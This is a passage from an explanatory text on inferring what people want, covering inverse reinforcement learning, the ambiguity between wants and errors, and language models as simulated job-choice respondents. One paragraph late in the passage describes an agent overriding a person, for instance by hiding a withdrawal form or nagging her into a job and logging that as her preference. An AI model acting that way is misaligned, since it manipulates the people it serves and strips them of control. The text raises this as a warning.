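Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same kind of reasoning to one person's behaviour over time. It searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour that maximises a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives three algorithms for inferring the reward function. Two require the person's behaviour in every situation as input, and the third works from a limited set of observations.

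An algorithm of this type needs a list of the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and a record of what she did. It then looks for rewards under which she could not have done better. In Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this condition takes the following form when rewards depend only on the situation:

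Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*\*) *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

Here *a*\* is the action she takes in situation *s*, *a* is any other action, *s*′ is a situation it may lead to, and *V*(*s*′) is the total reward she can expect from then on if she keeps acting as she does. The condition must hold for every situation and every alternative action.

Suppose the nurse can choose each month between the ward and the claims desk. A month on the ward is worth ln 72,000 + *b* to her, and a month of claims ln 80,000. If she chooses the ward every month, the condition requires *b* to be at least 0.105. Any larger value fits just as well, and watching her stay for ten more years wouldn't narrow the range. If the designer also lets the weight on pay vary, her choices would also fit her caring about nothing, because every action is optimal when all rewards are zero, as The Gradient's *Learning from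 humans* points out.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To resolve it, they proposed picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The nurse's margin grows with *b*, so this rule would raise *b* to the maximum the designer allowed. The agent could then conclude that no salary would persuade her to leave the ward.

A better remedy is to observe her facing different choices. If she turns down $85,000 from the insurer but accepts $90,000, then *b* is between 0.166 and 0.223. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* confirms that even perfect information about someone's optimal behaviour in one setting doesn't determine the reward, and offers a solution for cases where choices are partly random. Most later algorithms assume that people choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value,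 which is the logit model extended to sequences of actions. Under this assumption, which researchers call noisy rationality, the nurse pursues what she wants but makes random mistakes.

### Opposite wants behind the same behaviour

Real people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an algorithm can infer if it doesn't know what kind of mistakes a person makes. They describe her with two unknowns, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns her wants into actions, and it includes her biases, her forgetfulness and her false beliefs. What she does is the planner applied to the reward:

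*p*(*R*) = *π*

Here *π* is her policy, meaning what she does in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm is given *π* exactly, so more observation can't help. It only has to find the right pair of *p* and *R*.

The nurse's behaviour rules out no account of what she wants, because any reward function *R* can be paired with a planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*. The pair reproduces everything she does. The agent cannot protect itself by choosing a cautious plan either. For any plan, there is a reward function under which the plan's shortfall from the best possible plan is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

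Scientists often face many explanations that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. No fitting pair can be much simpler than *π* itself, because a program that has the pair can produce *π* just by applying *p* to *R*. Several absurd pairs come very close to this minimum, because they are little more than *π* with a few lines added:

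- The nurse wants nothing, and her planner produces *π* regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account she never makes a mistake.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest reward. On this account she is wrong every time.

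A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how far the nurse strays from her own interests in each situation, and human errors are irregular. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument. So a sensible pair contains information about whoever is doing the judging, which isn't in the nurse's behaviour.

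Armstrong and Mindermann present this part as a conjecture. Their evidence, which they call indicative rather than a proof, includes the fact that philosophers and economists have not found a simple procedure for separating wants from errors. The proof about the absurd pairs also has a gap, because a program's length depends on the programming language. The sensible pair would be the simplest in a language that had it built in as a single symbol. But a designer would already need to know the answer to write such a language, so the gap doesn't help in practice. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

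Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity doesn't distinguish a sensible pair of planner and rewards from its opposite. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before acting, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. The nurse's behaviour therefore fits both a nurse who loves her patients and is fairly good at getting what she wants, and one who can't stand them and is terrible at it. An agent that accepted the second explanation and tried to help her would take her off the ward.

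### Why the nurse turned down the offer

This ambiguity is more dangerous when the competing explanations are all believable than with the mirror image, which nobody is likely to build into an agent. Suppose the nurse turns down the insurer's $80,000 and stays on the ward for $72,000. The table gives four explanations of this choice, each with its own reward and planner.

| Reading | What she wants | How she decided | What the agent should do |
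|---|---|---|---|
| She loves the ward | Ward work, at a cost of $8,000 a year | She weighed the offers correctly | Look for better-paid ward jobs |
| She fears change | The claims job, once she has settled in | Dread of the move outweighed the benefits | Ask the hospital for a leave of absence so that she can try it |
| She never read the offer | Unknown | She missed the email | Show her the offer |
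| She misjudges the new job | Regular hours, which the insurer offers | She believes claims reviewers work nights | Correct the mistake |

An agent that guesses wrong could do harm. If she loves the ward but the agent infers that she fears change, it will pester her about a job she has sensibly refused. If she missed the email, an agent that takes her silence for devotion to the ward will stop showing her office jobs, and she may never find out why.

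Some of these readings are easy to test. The agent can send her a summary of the offer with the hours at the top and see whether she changes her mind. Fear of change is harder to test. Staying put may be something she values, in which case it belongs in *R* and the agent should respect it. Or it may be a bias that keeps her from a job she would have enjoyed, in which case it belongs in *p* and the agent might try to help her overcome it. She would turn down the same jobs in both cases. If she later said she regretted staying, the agent would still have to decide whether to trust her hindsight more than her original decision.

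People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Algorithms that infer motives need such assumptions too, and the replies to Armstrong and Mindermann's result differ mainly in which ones they adopt.

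### Building in assumptions about error

Noisy rationality is an assumption about error, and so is the economist's habit of treating people's choices as their preferences. Sorkin's ranking relies on a similar assumption, treating moves that aren't layoffs as choices with some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is often a good enough approximation. It fails when people keep making the same mistake, because the algorithm counts the repetition as evidence of what they want.

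A designer can instead specify the errors people make. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier researchers who built particular biases into their algorithms, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and estimated people's preferences and the strength of the bias together. This works if the designer has picked the right biases, but psychologists have catalogued hundreds to choose from.

Another approach is to learn a person's errors from tasks whose goal is known. An agent might watch the nurse look for the cheapest phone contract, see how she falls short, and assume that she falls short in the same way when she looks for a job. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They got only a very limited benefit, which they blamed on their neural network being brittle. Even with better software, the approach would still rely on the assumption that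 errors carry over from one task to another, which could fail if the nurse is careless about phone contracts because they don't matter much to her.

The agent could also look at how the nurse reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who matches Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that she will lose. These opposite wants lead to the same move through different reasoning. Nobody can read that reasoning in a brain, but an agent with access to the nurse's inbox can at least see whether she opened the offer.

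The obvious remaining step is to ask her. But answers come from a planner as well, and an algorithm that learns from them needs a model of how people answer. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied algorithms that show people two short stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. Nearly all of these algorithms assume that people add up the rewards within each stretch. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each stretch falls short of the best available decisions:

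regret = *V*\*(start) − (rewards along the way + *V*\*(end))

*V*\* is the value of a situation if everything from then on goes as well as it can. Suppose the nurse's best possible future is worth 100. A year of agency night shifts would bring rewards of 6 and leave her exhausted, with a future worth 90. A year of retraining would bring rewards of 4 and leave her with a future worth 96. The night shifts total 96, a regret of 4, and the retraining totals 100, a regret of 0, so she says the retraining year is better. An agent that assumed she was only adding up the year's rewards would wrongly conclude that she enjoys retraining more than night shifts, and might keep enrolling her on courses.

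Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted people's real answers better in a simple grid-world task, and that agents trained with it behaved more as people wanted. They also proved that enough answers based on regret identify a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one, while answers based on added-up rewards may not. The regret model assumes that people recognise a good decision when they see one, which is less likely in unfamiliar situations, so the nurse can judge a shift on a ward far better than a career in insurance.

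### What a correctly modelled mistake reveals

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested whether errors make a person's motives harder to infer, using simulated people whose true rewards they knew. They altered the equation that describes perfect planning to make some people short-sighted, for example, and others over-optimistic or averse to losses. An algorithm then used each person's actions in small random environments to calculate the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions.

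When the algorithm correctly modelled people's irrationality, almost every type of irrationality could, at some strength, make their motives easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Loss aversion was the exception. A simulation of a driver merging into traffic shows why. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, so an observer started with an uncertainty of ln 4, or 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever they wanted, and watching them reduced the uncertainty only to 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Watching them reduced the uncertainty by about half, to 0.690.

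A far-sighted nurse who is saving to become a midwife might take the claims job for a year for the extra money, whether or not she loves the ward. A short-sighted nurse would take it only if she didn't much mind leaving her patients, so her choice is better evidence of how she feels about the ward.

The benefit depends on the model being right, though it may not need to be perfect. When Chan and colleagues had the algorithm treat biased people as noisily rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guesses. In one environment, a short-sighted person headed for a small reward nearby because the large one lay beyond her planning horizon, and the algorithm treated this as evidence that she didn't value the large one. An algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed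 noisy rationality, and so did one that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. All the people in the study were simulated, each with a single bias, whereas real people have several at once.

### People who discount the future unevenly

Most algorithms of this kind assume that people discount the future at a steady rate, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *γ* is at most 1. Behavioural scientists find that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, which uses the weight 1/(1 + *kt*). This weight falls steeply at first and more gently later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have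 a reward of 30. With *k* = 1, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 on the day of purchase, so the person buys the membership. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

People with the same reward function can make different choices about a gym membership, depending partly on how well they know themselves. Someone naive buys the membership and never uses it. Someone who foresees that she will give up doesn't buy it, and someone who can keep to her original plan buys it and exercises. An agent therefore has to know which type it is watching to infer what she wants.

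Even that isn't enough. The nurse could be in the gym-goer's position, with a midwifery course instead of a membership. She is naive, enrols, and drops out when the training begins. The table compares two accounts of her behaviour, with *k* = 1 in both.

| | Enrolling | Training | New career | Value of enrolling, to her, on the day | Value of training, to her, when it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
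| She wants to be a midwife | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| She just likes signing up for things | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last two columns determine what she does, and they are the same for both accounts, so we can't tell the accounts apart from a record of her enrolling and dropping out. But if all three stages counted equally, finishing the course would be worth 13 points on the first account, while on the second she would be better off dropping out. The agent should therefore help her through the training if the first account is right and leave her alone if the second is.

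Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. If a person discounts unevenly, then in nearly every environment of the type they study, another reward function explains her behaviour equally well but has a different best plan under steady discounting. This holds even with unlimited data and a correct model of how she discounts. The result is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that short-sighted people can be easier to read, because their algorithm had a short list of possible rewards, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward. A designer who can rule out implausible wants in advance is between these two cases. The proof shows only that a misleading alternative exists, and an algorithm may not choose it.

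An agent that concludes a person makes mistakes has a reason to interfere. If it infers that the nurse wants to be a midwife, stopping her from dropping out would improve her life by its own measure, whether it encouraged her or hid the withdrawal form. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine serving the preferences of an irrational person would gain by taking control away from her. An agent can also mislead itself by influencing the behaviour it learns from. A system might show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the sales that they love the product. If an agent nags the nurse into the claims job and records her acceptance as a preference, the record mostly reflects the nagging. Agents that stay uncertain about the reward have less reason to override her.

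This ambiguity doesn't matter for a program that only has to predict what the nurse will do. Every pair of planner and reward that fits her behaviour perfectly makes the same predictions, including the pair in which she wants nothing. A hospital planning its recruitment can therefore ignore whether a nurse loves the ward or is afraid to leave it, at least until it changes something that affects only one of those motives.

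## Predicting workers' choices with language models

A hospital can forecast how many nurses will accept a ward job without knowing their motives, but it needs data on their choices, and few hospitals have much. A language model might make up for the missing data. It has been trained on a huge amount of human writing, so the hospital can describe two jobs to it and ask which one a nurse would take. An AI model that answers as a person or a population would is called a simulated respondent.

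In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) make the case for trying to predict people's choices with language models. Many kinds of writing show what people value, they say, including Jane Austen's portraits of marriage and ambition, online threads about career regret, and obituaries. These texts seldom put a price on anything, but a model trained on enough of them may have learned roughly how much of one good thing people will give up for another. Companies also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which adds information about what people approve of.

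Sceptics reply that language models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce patterns in text without understanding them. On this view, a model that compares two jobs picks the description that sounds nicer. It could predict that people prefer a lottery win to an assault, but not how much pay they would give up to work on a calmer ward.

A model could also learn people's mistakes from what they write. Rynes and colleagues reported that people understate how much pay matters to them, and Heath found that they overstate how much it matters to others. A model trained on what people write about themselves and about others might underestimate or overestimate how much pay matters.

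### Choosing between two lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and about 3,000 Americans the same pairs of short accounts of completed lives and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" In a sample story, a folk musician called Mia tours with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis.

A research assistant had written 28 basic stories by November 2022, before language models were widely available. The researchers then varied the details at random, raising or lowering income by up to a third and setting age at death between 60 and 90. In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence about hardship at work. In Mia's story, for example, that sentence describes the lack of privacy on the road and tense arguments with her siblings.

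The human answers came from an online survey in spring 2025. The researchers dropped people who rushed or failed checks for AI-written responses, leaving 2,907 people and 29,748 choices. They weighted this sample to match the adult population. They then gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. In one run it had to reply at once with a single letter, and in another it could reason first. The researchers collected the model's answers before they published the human results, so the model is very unlikely to have copied them.

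The table compares how well the model's choice and another person's choice predict what a person chooses. The last row gives the share of choices that stayed the same when a person or the model faced the same pair again. For people, the repeat came four weeks later.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, replying at once | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
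| Share of choices that match | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Share unchanged on a repeat | 74% | 92% | 94% |

GPT-5.4's answers are a better guide to which life a stranger would choose than another person's answers are. The model's lead is modest, since a coin toss would match half the time, and part of it comes from its consistency. People often contradict themselves, so one person's answer doesn't reliably predict even their own next answer.

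### Separating noise, disagreement and error

Abdel Haq and colleagues used the repeated choices to work out why the matches fall so far short of 100 per cent. They assume that a person answers at random with probability *ν* (nu) and otherwise picks the story she truly prefers. Her two answers to the same pair then tell the same story only if neither was random, which gives:

correlation between her two answers = (1 − *ν*)²

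The measured correlation is 0.489, so *ν* is 1 − √0.489, or 30 per cent. The same calculation gives about 9 per cent for GPT-5.4 when it replies at once and 6 per cent when it reasons first.

When one person answers twice, the choices correlate at 0.49, but the choices of two different people correlate at only 0.22. Both comparisons contain the same amount of noise, so the gap must come from differences in what people want. To estimate how many people hold each preference, the researchers assume that the split in opinion varies between pairs of stories, following a symmetrical distribution with one unknown parameter. They estimate that on average 80 per cent of people truly prefer one story and 20 per cent the other. Noise narrows the split in a survey to about 71 and 29.

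The last quantity is the model's accuracy. A version of GPT-5.4 that always knew the majority's true preference, and was otherwise as noisy as the real one, would correlate with people's choices at:

0.70 × 0.91 × (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ 0.38

The first two numbers account for noise in people's choices and in the model's, and the bracket accounts for people who disagree with the majority. The measured correlation was 0.33, or 86 per cent of the best possible. Under the researchers' assumptions, this means GPT-5.4 can identify the majority's preference for 86 per cent of pairs and guesses on the rest. With reasoning, the figure is 92 per cent. Both estimates have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from just over 60 per cent to 100 per cent.

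The method counts every changed answer as noise, including those of people who truly changed their minds in the four weeks. It would also understate the noise if people remembered their first answers.

### Wrong for one person in five

A model that knew the majority's preference on every pair would still be wrong about what one person in five really wants on a typical pair, because it would have no information about who is in the minority. It would match about 71 per cent of people's actual choices. GPT-5.4 already matches 68 per cent, so better knowledge of the average American can improve predictions very little.

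The average minority share of one in five includes many lopsided choices. If the researchers' assumption about how opinion splits is right, the minority is larger than a third in about a quarter of pairs. Career questions probably fall disproportionately in that quarter, since few people ask an agent about a decision that almost everybody would make the same way. But two whole lives differ in more ways than two nursing jobs do, and nobody has used this method to estimate the minority share for job offers.

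A model's prediction can also depend on which story comes first, especially when the decision is close. People were slightly biased by the order, and GPT-5.4, when it replied at once, had a bias five times as strong in the opposite direction. In a separate test with the older GPT-4o, swapping the stories changed its stated probability by about 11 percentage points when it was at least 80 per cent sure, and by about 28 when it was less than 60 per cent sure. An agent that compares two offers for the nurse should at least ask its model twice, once with the ward first and once with the claims job first.

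### What hardship at work is worth

Because income varied at random, Abdel Haq and colleagues could also calculate, for both people and the model, how much income would make up for a sentence about hardship. Choice experiments estimate willingness to pay in the same way. GPT-5.4's answers placed 32 per cent less value on avoiding hardship at work than people's did when it replied at once, and 75 per cent more when it reasoned first. Chance could explain either gap, but the two estimates have very different consequences.

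Suppose nurses would give up 15 per cent of their pay to avoid the pressure at the insurer. The estimate from the model's immediate answers would be roughly 10 per cent, and the estimate from its reasoned answers roughly 26 per cent. The ward pays 10 per cent less than the claims job, so a nurse might choose either job on the first estimate but would clearly choose the ward on the second. Yet reasoning had made the model better at predicting which story people would pick. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps a model identify what stands out in a story, but is less helpful for weighing things that every story contains, such as income and length of life.

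GPT-5.4 came closer to people in how it valued the stories as a whole. The researchers estimated the value in income of each of the 28 basic stories, apart from the details they had varied. Each estimate covers family, friendships and type of career together. The model put higher values on the stories that people valued more, and when it replied without reasoning, its values rose almost one for one with theirs (a slope of 1.00, against 1.28 with reasoning).

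None of this was designed to test whether models overrate pay as a motive, but it bears on the question. A model that overvalued money would put too low a price on everything else. When it answered without reasoning first, GPT-5.4 put too low a price on avoiding hardship, but it priced a longer life 44 per cent higher than people did. Abdel Haq and colleagues also tested six older or smaller OpenAI models. Of the eight sets of answers, three valued avoiding hardship less than people did and five valued it more, including all three from models that reasoned first. So the evidence shows no general tilt towards pay. However, the models had to choose a life for themselves, whereas Heath's subjects were judging what motivates others. A model asked to describe a call-centre worker's motives might still overrate pay, as his students did.

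### Abrupt switches between jobs

In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave AI models the job choices that Mas and Pallais had given to call-centre applicants. They compared eight language models with ten decision models, a new type of model that reads a situation, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Each model chose between the standard office job and each of five alternatives, such as home working, at 29 different pay gaps. The researchers repeated each question with the jobs in both orders, which gave 696 answers per alternative.

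As the pay gap widened, the share of human applicants who took the better-paid job rose gradually. The language models mostly stayed with one job until the gap reached a certain size, then switched almost completely to the other. If a hundred nurses shared the nurse's invented weights and the insurer paid $80,000, about 35 would choose the ward if it paid $60,000, 50 at $68,000 and 57 at $72,000. A model that switches abruptly at $68,000 would wrongly lead the hospital to expect no applicants at $67,000 and a hundred at $69,000.

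Language models are too consistent to stand in for a crowd, because repeated runs of one model vary less than the choices of different people. Decision models came closer to the applicants' gradual curve, especially the four that score highest on a general index of decision-making. Saxena and colleagues measured the area between each model's curve and the applicants', which is roughly the model's error in predicting the pay gap at which people switch. The best decision model was off by $1.14 an hour and the best language model by $1.55.

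Those errors are large for jobs that paid about $17 an hour, since applicants valued the option of working from home at only $1.33. A recruiter could use such a model to estimate the general shape of the response, but could hardly rely on it to set pay.

The curves describe attentive people, because the researchers removed the estimated effect of careless answers from the human data. The AI models made almost no careless choices, apart from one decision model that was close to random. A hospital that wants to forecast real applications would have to add carelessness back in. It would also have to decide what a decision model's probability means. A probability of 0.57 for the ward could mean that 57 nurses in a hundred would take it, or that the model leans only slightly towards predicting that this nurse would. The call-centre comparison supports only the first interpretation.

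The models may have seen the results in training, since Mas and Pallais published them in 2017 and the companies trained the models years later. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge this and add that training on a study doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it. The language models' abrupt switches are an example. But the decision models' better fit could still come partly from memory. The life-story study is stronger on this point because its human results were unpublished.

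Saxena and colleagues also used a household spending survey and several economic games, in which people divide money or take risks. The four leading decision models again matched the spread of human answers more closely than language models did, but in the games the language models were better at predicting the most common answer. An agent that must predict the most likely choice may therefore need a different model from a hospital that must forecast a hundred choices.

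### Adding personal details

The obvious way to predict the minority's choices is to tell the model about each person. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4, first adding each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. They then added the answers to eight questions about attitudes, including how willing the person was to work extra for more pay and how much a comfortable income and a long life mattered to them. One would expect these answers to help the model predict choices between lives that differ in the same ways.

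Personal details hardly improved the model's predictions. When the model replied at once, the correlation with the person's choices rose from 0.326 to 0.330 with the basic facts and to 0.356 with the attitudes. When it reasoned first, the correlation rose from 0.356 to 0.360 with the basic facts, then fell to 0.331 with the attitudes. The details changed the model's choices more than a simple repeat would have, but the changes had little to do with what the person wanted. Its estimates of how much people value the basic stories mostly got worse too.

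A model may not have learned how people's preferences relate to facts about them, because much of its training text contains little information about who wrote it. A nurse who posts about hating night shifts rarely mentions her age or how many children she has.

### The part of a preference that belongs to one question

Other researchers have built simulated respondents from much more detailed information about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand people for up to two hours each and gave the interviews to a language model. They reported that the simulated respondents reproduced people's answers to a large American survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later.

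Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why a figure like this can mislead. People's answers to many questions are close to the average, so a program that predicts the average answer for everybody scores well without using any information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the scoring for another project, in which Toubia and colleagues built simulated respondents from the answers of about 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. The language model was 89.0 per cent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, while predicting the average for everybody was 92.6 per cent as accurate. Ahn and colleagues didn't rescore Park's interview-based respondents, which may do better.

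One study compared released predictions with the average in four datasets, and the average was more accurate in all of them, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. Of the 52 papers it examined that applied simulated respondents, only six checked predictions against the same person's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported a comparison with the average.

To see what the models miss, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts:

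answer = average answer + general tilt + question-specific part + noise

Suppose nurses on average rate caring for patients at 70 out of 100 and reviewing documents at 50, while one nurse rates them at 85 and 45. She is 15 points above average on patients and 5 below on documents. Her general tilt is the mean of those two deviations, +5. Subtracting it leaves question-specific parts of +10 for patients and −10 for documents, if we ignore noise.

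Only the question-specific part can make her rank the two kinds of work differently from the average nurse, because the general tilt raises both ratings equally. Ahn and colleagues could separate lasting differences from noise because Toubia's participants had answered some of the questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answers, 55 per cent was question-specific and stable, 6 per cent was general tilt and 39 per cent was noise.

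The language model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. The model recovered about a quarter on ten questions about which policies people supported and almost nothing on 29 others. The descriptions probably contained more information relevant to policy, although Ahn and colleagues can't rule out that the model used them badly on the other questions. For a career agent, this suggests that one question about night shifts is more useful than a long personality test.

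Ahn and colleagues tested whether the usual remedies improve a model's predictions. In 18 further studies, they measured how much of the variation between people the predictions explained once the average answers were removed. The figure was 0.1 per cent when the model had no information about the person, 2.2 per cent when it was given basic facts and 4.4 per cent when it was given the full record of the person's earlier survey answers. Changing the instructions or the model did not raise the figure above 4.4 per cent. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so a later one may do better.

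Fine-tuning, which means further training on a particular kind of data, did more harm than good in the 18 studies. The fine-tuned model's answers varied almost as much as people's did, while the original model's varied much less. But the fine-tuned model was worse at predicting which person would give which answer. A hospital that simulated a hundred nurses this way could see a realistic spread of opinions without realizing that the model had assigned them to the wrong nurses.

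### Too rational, and too extreme

Models also make systematic errors about how people decide. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large dataset of human decisions. Whether the models were choosing on people's behalf or predicting their choices, their answers were closer to expected value theory than to the human data. In that theory, a person multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total.

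Suppose the insurer offers the nurse $84,000, with a one in ten chance that she loses the job at the start and earns nothing that year. The expected pay is $75,600, more than the ward's secure $72,000, so a nurse who went by expected value would take the offer. But according to the choice experiments, people would give up 17.9 per cent of their pay to avoid a risk of this size. That makes the offer worth only about $69,000 to a typical worker, who would choose the ward. This is reasonable, since losing a job does more harm than losing a year's pay, but a model that leaned towards expected value would wrongly predict that the nurse would take the insurer's job.

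Liu and colleagues also gave models and people examples of others' decisions and asked what those others wanted. The models' answers closely matched people's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. An agent that assumes this would conclude that a nurse who turned down the claims job must love the ward, and her friends would probably say the same. A model's agreement with human judges is therefore weak evidence that it has inferred her motives correctly.

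These models were from 2024, and newer ones may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) repeated many classic experiments on human biases across several families of models. They found that in tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answer more like people. In tasks about beliefs, such as judging how likely something is, advanced models often give the rational answer instead. So an agent might be right about how much the nurse dislikes risk but fail to predict that she will misjudge the risk.

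Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, told three language models to choose between hotel rooms as a user's assistant, and the models' trade-offs were far from people's. The rooms differed in seven ways, including price, which ranged from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. The table shows the value of three features in Hong Kong dollars, as implied by the models' choices, next to an earlier estimate for real guests in Hong Kong.

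| Feature | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

Reusens and colleagues treat the guests' values as a reference point rather than the right answer, because those values come from a particular group some years ago. Compared with the guests, all three models undervalued the view and greatly overvalued the club and the right to cancel. The wording may be part of the reason. The club's description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, and when the researchers cut those words, Llama's value for the club fell from 1,874 to 864. An employer could exploit this by describing its wellness programme at length and its night shifts briefly.

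Personal details made the models' valuations more extreme. When the user was on a business trip and their company paid for everything, Gemini's choices implied that the club was worth more than 92,000 Hong Kong dollars a night, about thirty times the price of the most expensive room. When the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and the other two models did so more than 95 per cent of the time. Real students on a budget will sometimes pay a little more for a much better room. Similarly, an agent told that the nurse has a mortgage might recommend the claims job however miserable it was, and an agent told that nursing is her vocation might advise her to stay on the ward at almost any salary.

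### What optimists and sceptics disagree about

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) make one of the strongest cases for optimism in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature*. According to Saxena and colleagues, the paper found that models can accurately predict how much a treatment changes people's answers, even in studies that appeared after the models were trained, so memory can't explain the accuracy. But a treatment's effect is a difference between the averages of two groups, and a model could predict it while knowing very little about any one person. For example, a model could correctly predict that news of colleagues' salaries makes low-paid workers less satisfied, without being able to tell which of them would mind.

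Other optimists train models on human decisions directly. Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning a language model on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of participants who weren't in the training data better than existing psychological models did. When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, its input includes their earlier choices in the experiment, an advantage that a description of the person doesn't provide.

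Susan Athey and colleagues took a similar approach to careers with LABOR-LLM. They turned survey records of people's working lives into text resembling a CV and fine-tuned language models to predict the next occupation, and they report better predictions than earlier methods. Such a model learns from the jobs people took rather than from what they wrote about work. A hospital could use it to estimate how likely a nurse with a given history is to move into insurance, but the estimate wouldn't show whether she should.

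Sceptics doubt that fine-tuning carries over to new situations. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that its makers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. Its predictions explained 7.6 per cent of the variation between people around the average answers in those experiments, but 0.7 per cent in 40 experiments it hadn't trained on, which was less than an ordinary model explained. A second version, trained differently, explained 1.8 per cent in the new experiments, about the same as the ordinary model. A career agent would face this problem whenever a new kind of job appeared.

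Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, list further reasons for doubt. Models are less averse to losses than people are and prefer immediate rewards more strongly. They are trained mostly on English-language and Western text, and simulate people in Japan or South Africa less well than people in the United States. Some also detect that they are being tested and change their answers. Most of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so it is a weaker guide to current systems than the experiments with GPT-5.4.

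Nobody has settled whether the models fail at individuals because the descriptions lack the necessary information or because the models don't use it. In one relevant comparison, Ahn and colleagues gave the same survey records to ridge regression, a simple statistical method that learns how much weight to give each of many variables. It explained 9.0 per cent of the variation between people in the 18 studies and 15.4 per cent in Toubia's data, compared with 4.4 and 5.3 per cent for the language models. The records therefore contained more predictive information than the models extracted.

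The regression had an advantage because it could learn from other participants' answers to each question. A career service with many users could have the same advantage. It could ask a few hundred nurses to rate ward work and claims work, learn which details of their records go with liking each, and apply the result to the next nurse who signs up. Judging by Toubia's data, this would still leave about three-quarters of her stable differences from the average unexplained.

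## Deciding when the agent should act and when it should ask

Even with the best of these predictions, an agent is unsure what a particular nurse wants, and it still has to recommend one of her two job offers. It can act on its best guess or interrupt her with a question. Decision theorists worked out in the 1960s how to calculate how much asking is worth.

### What an answer is worth

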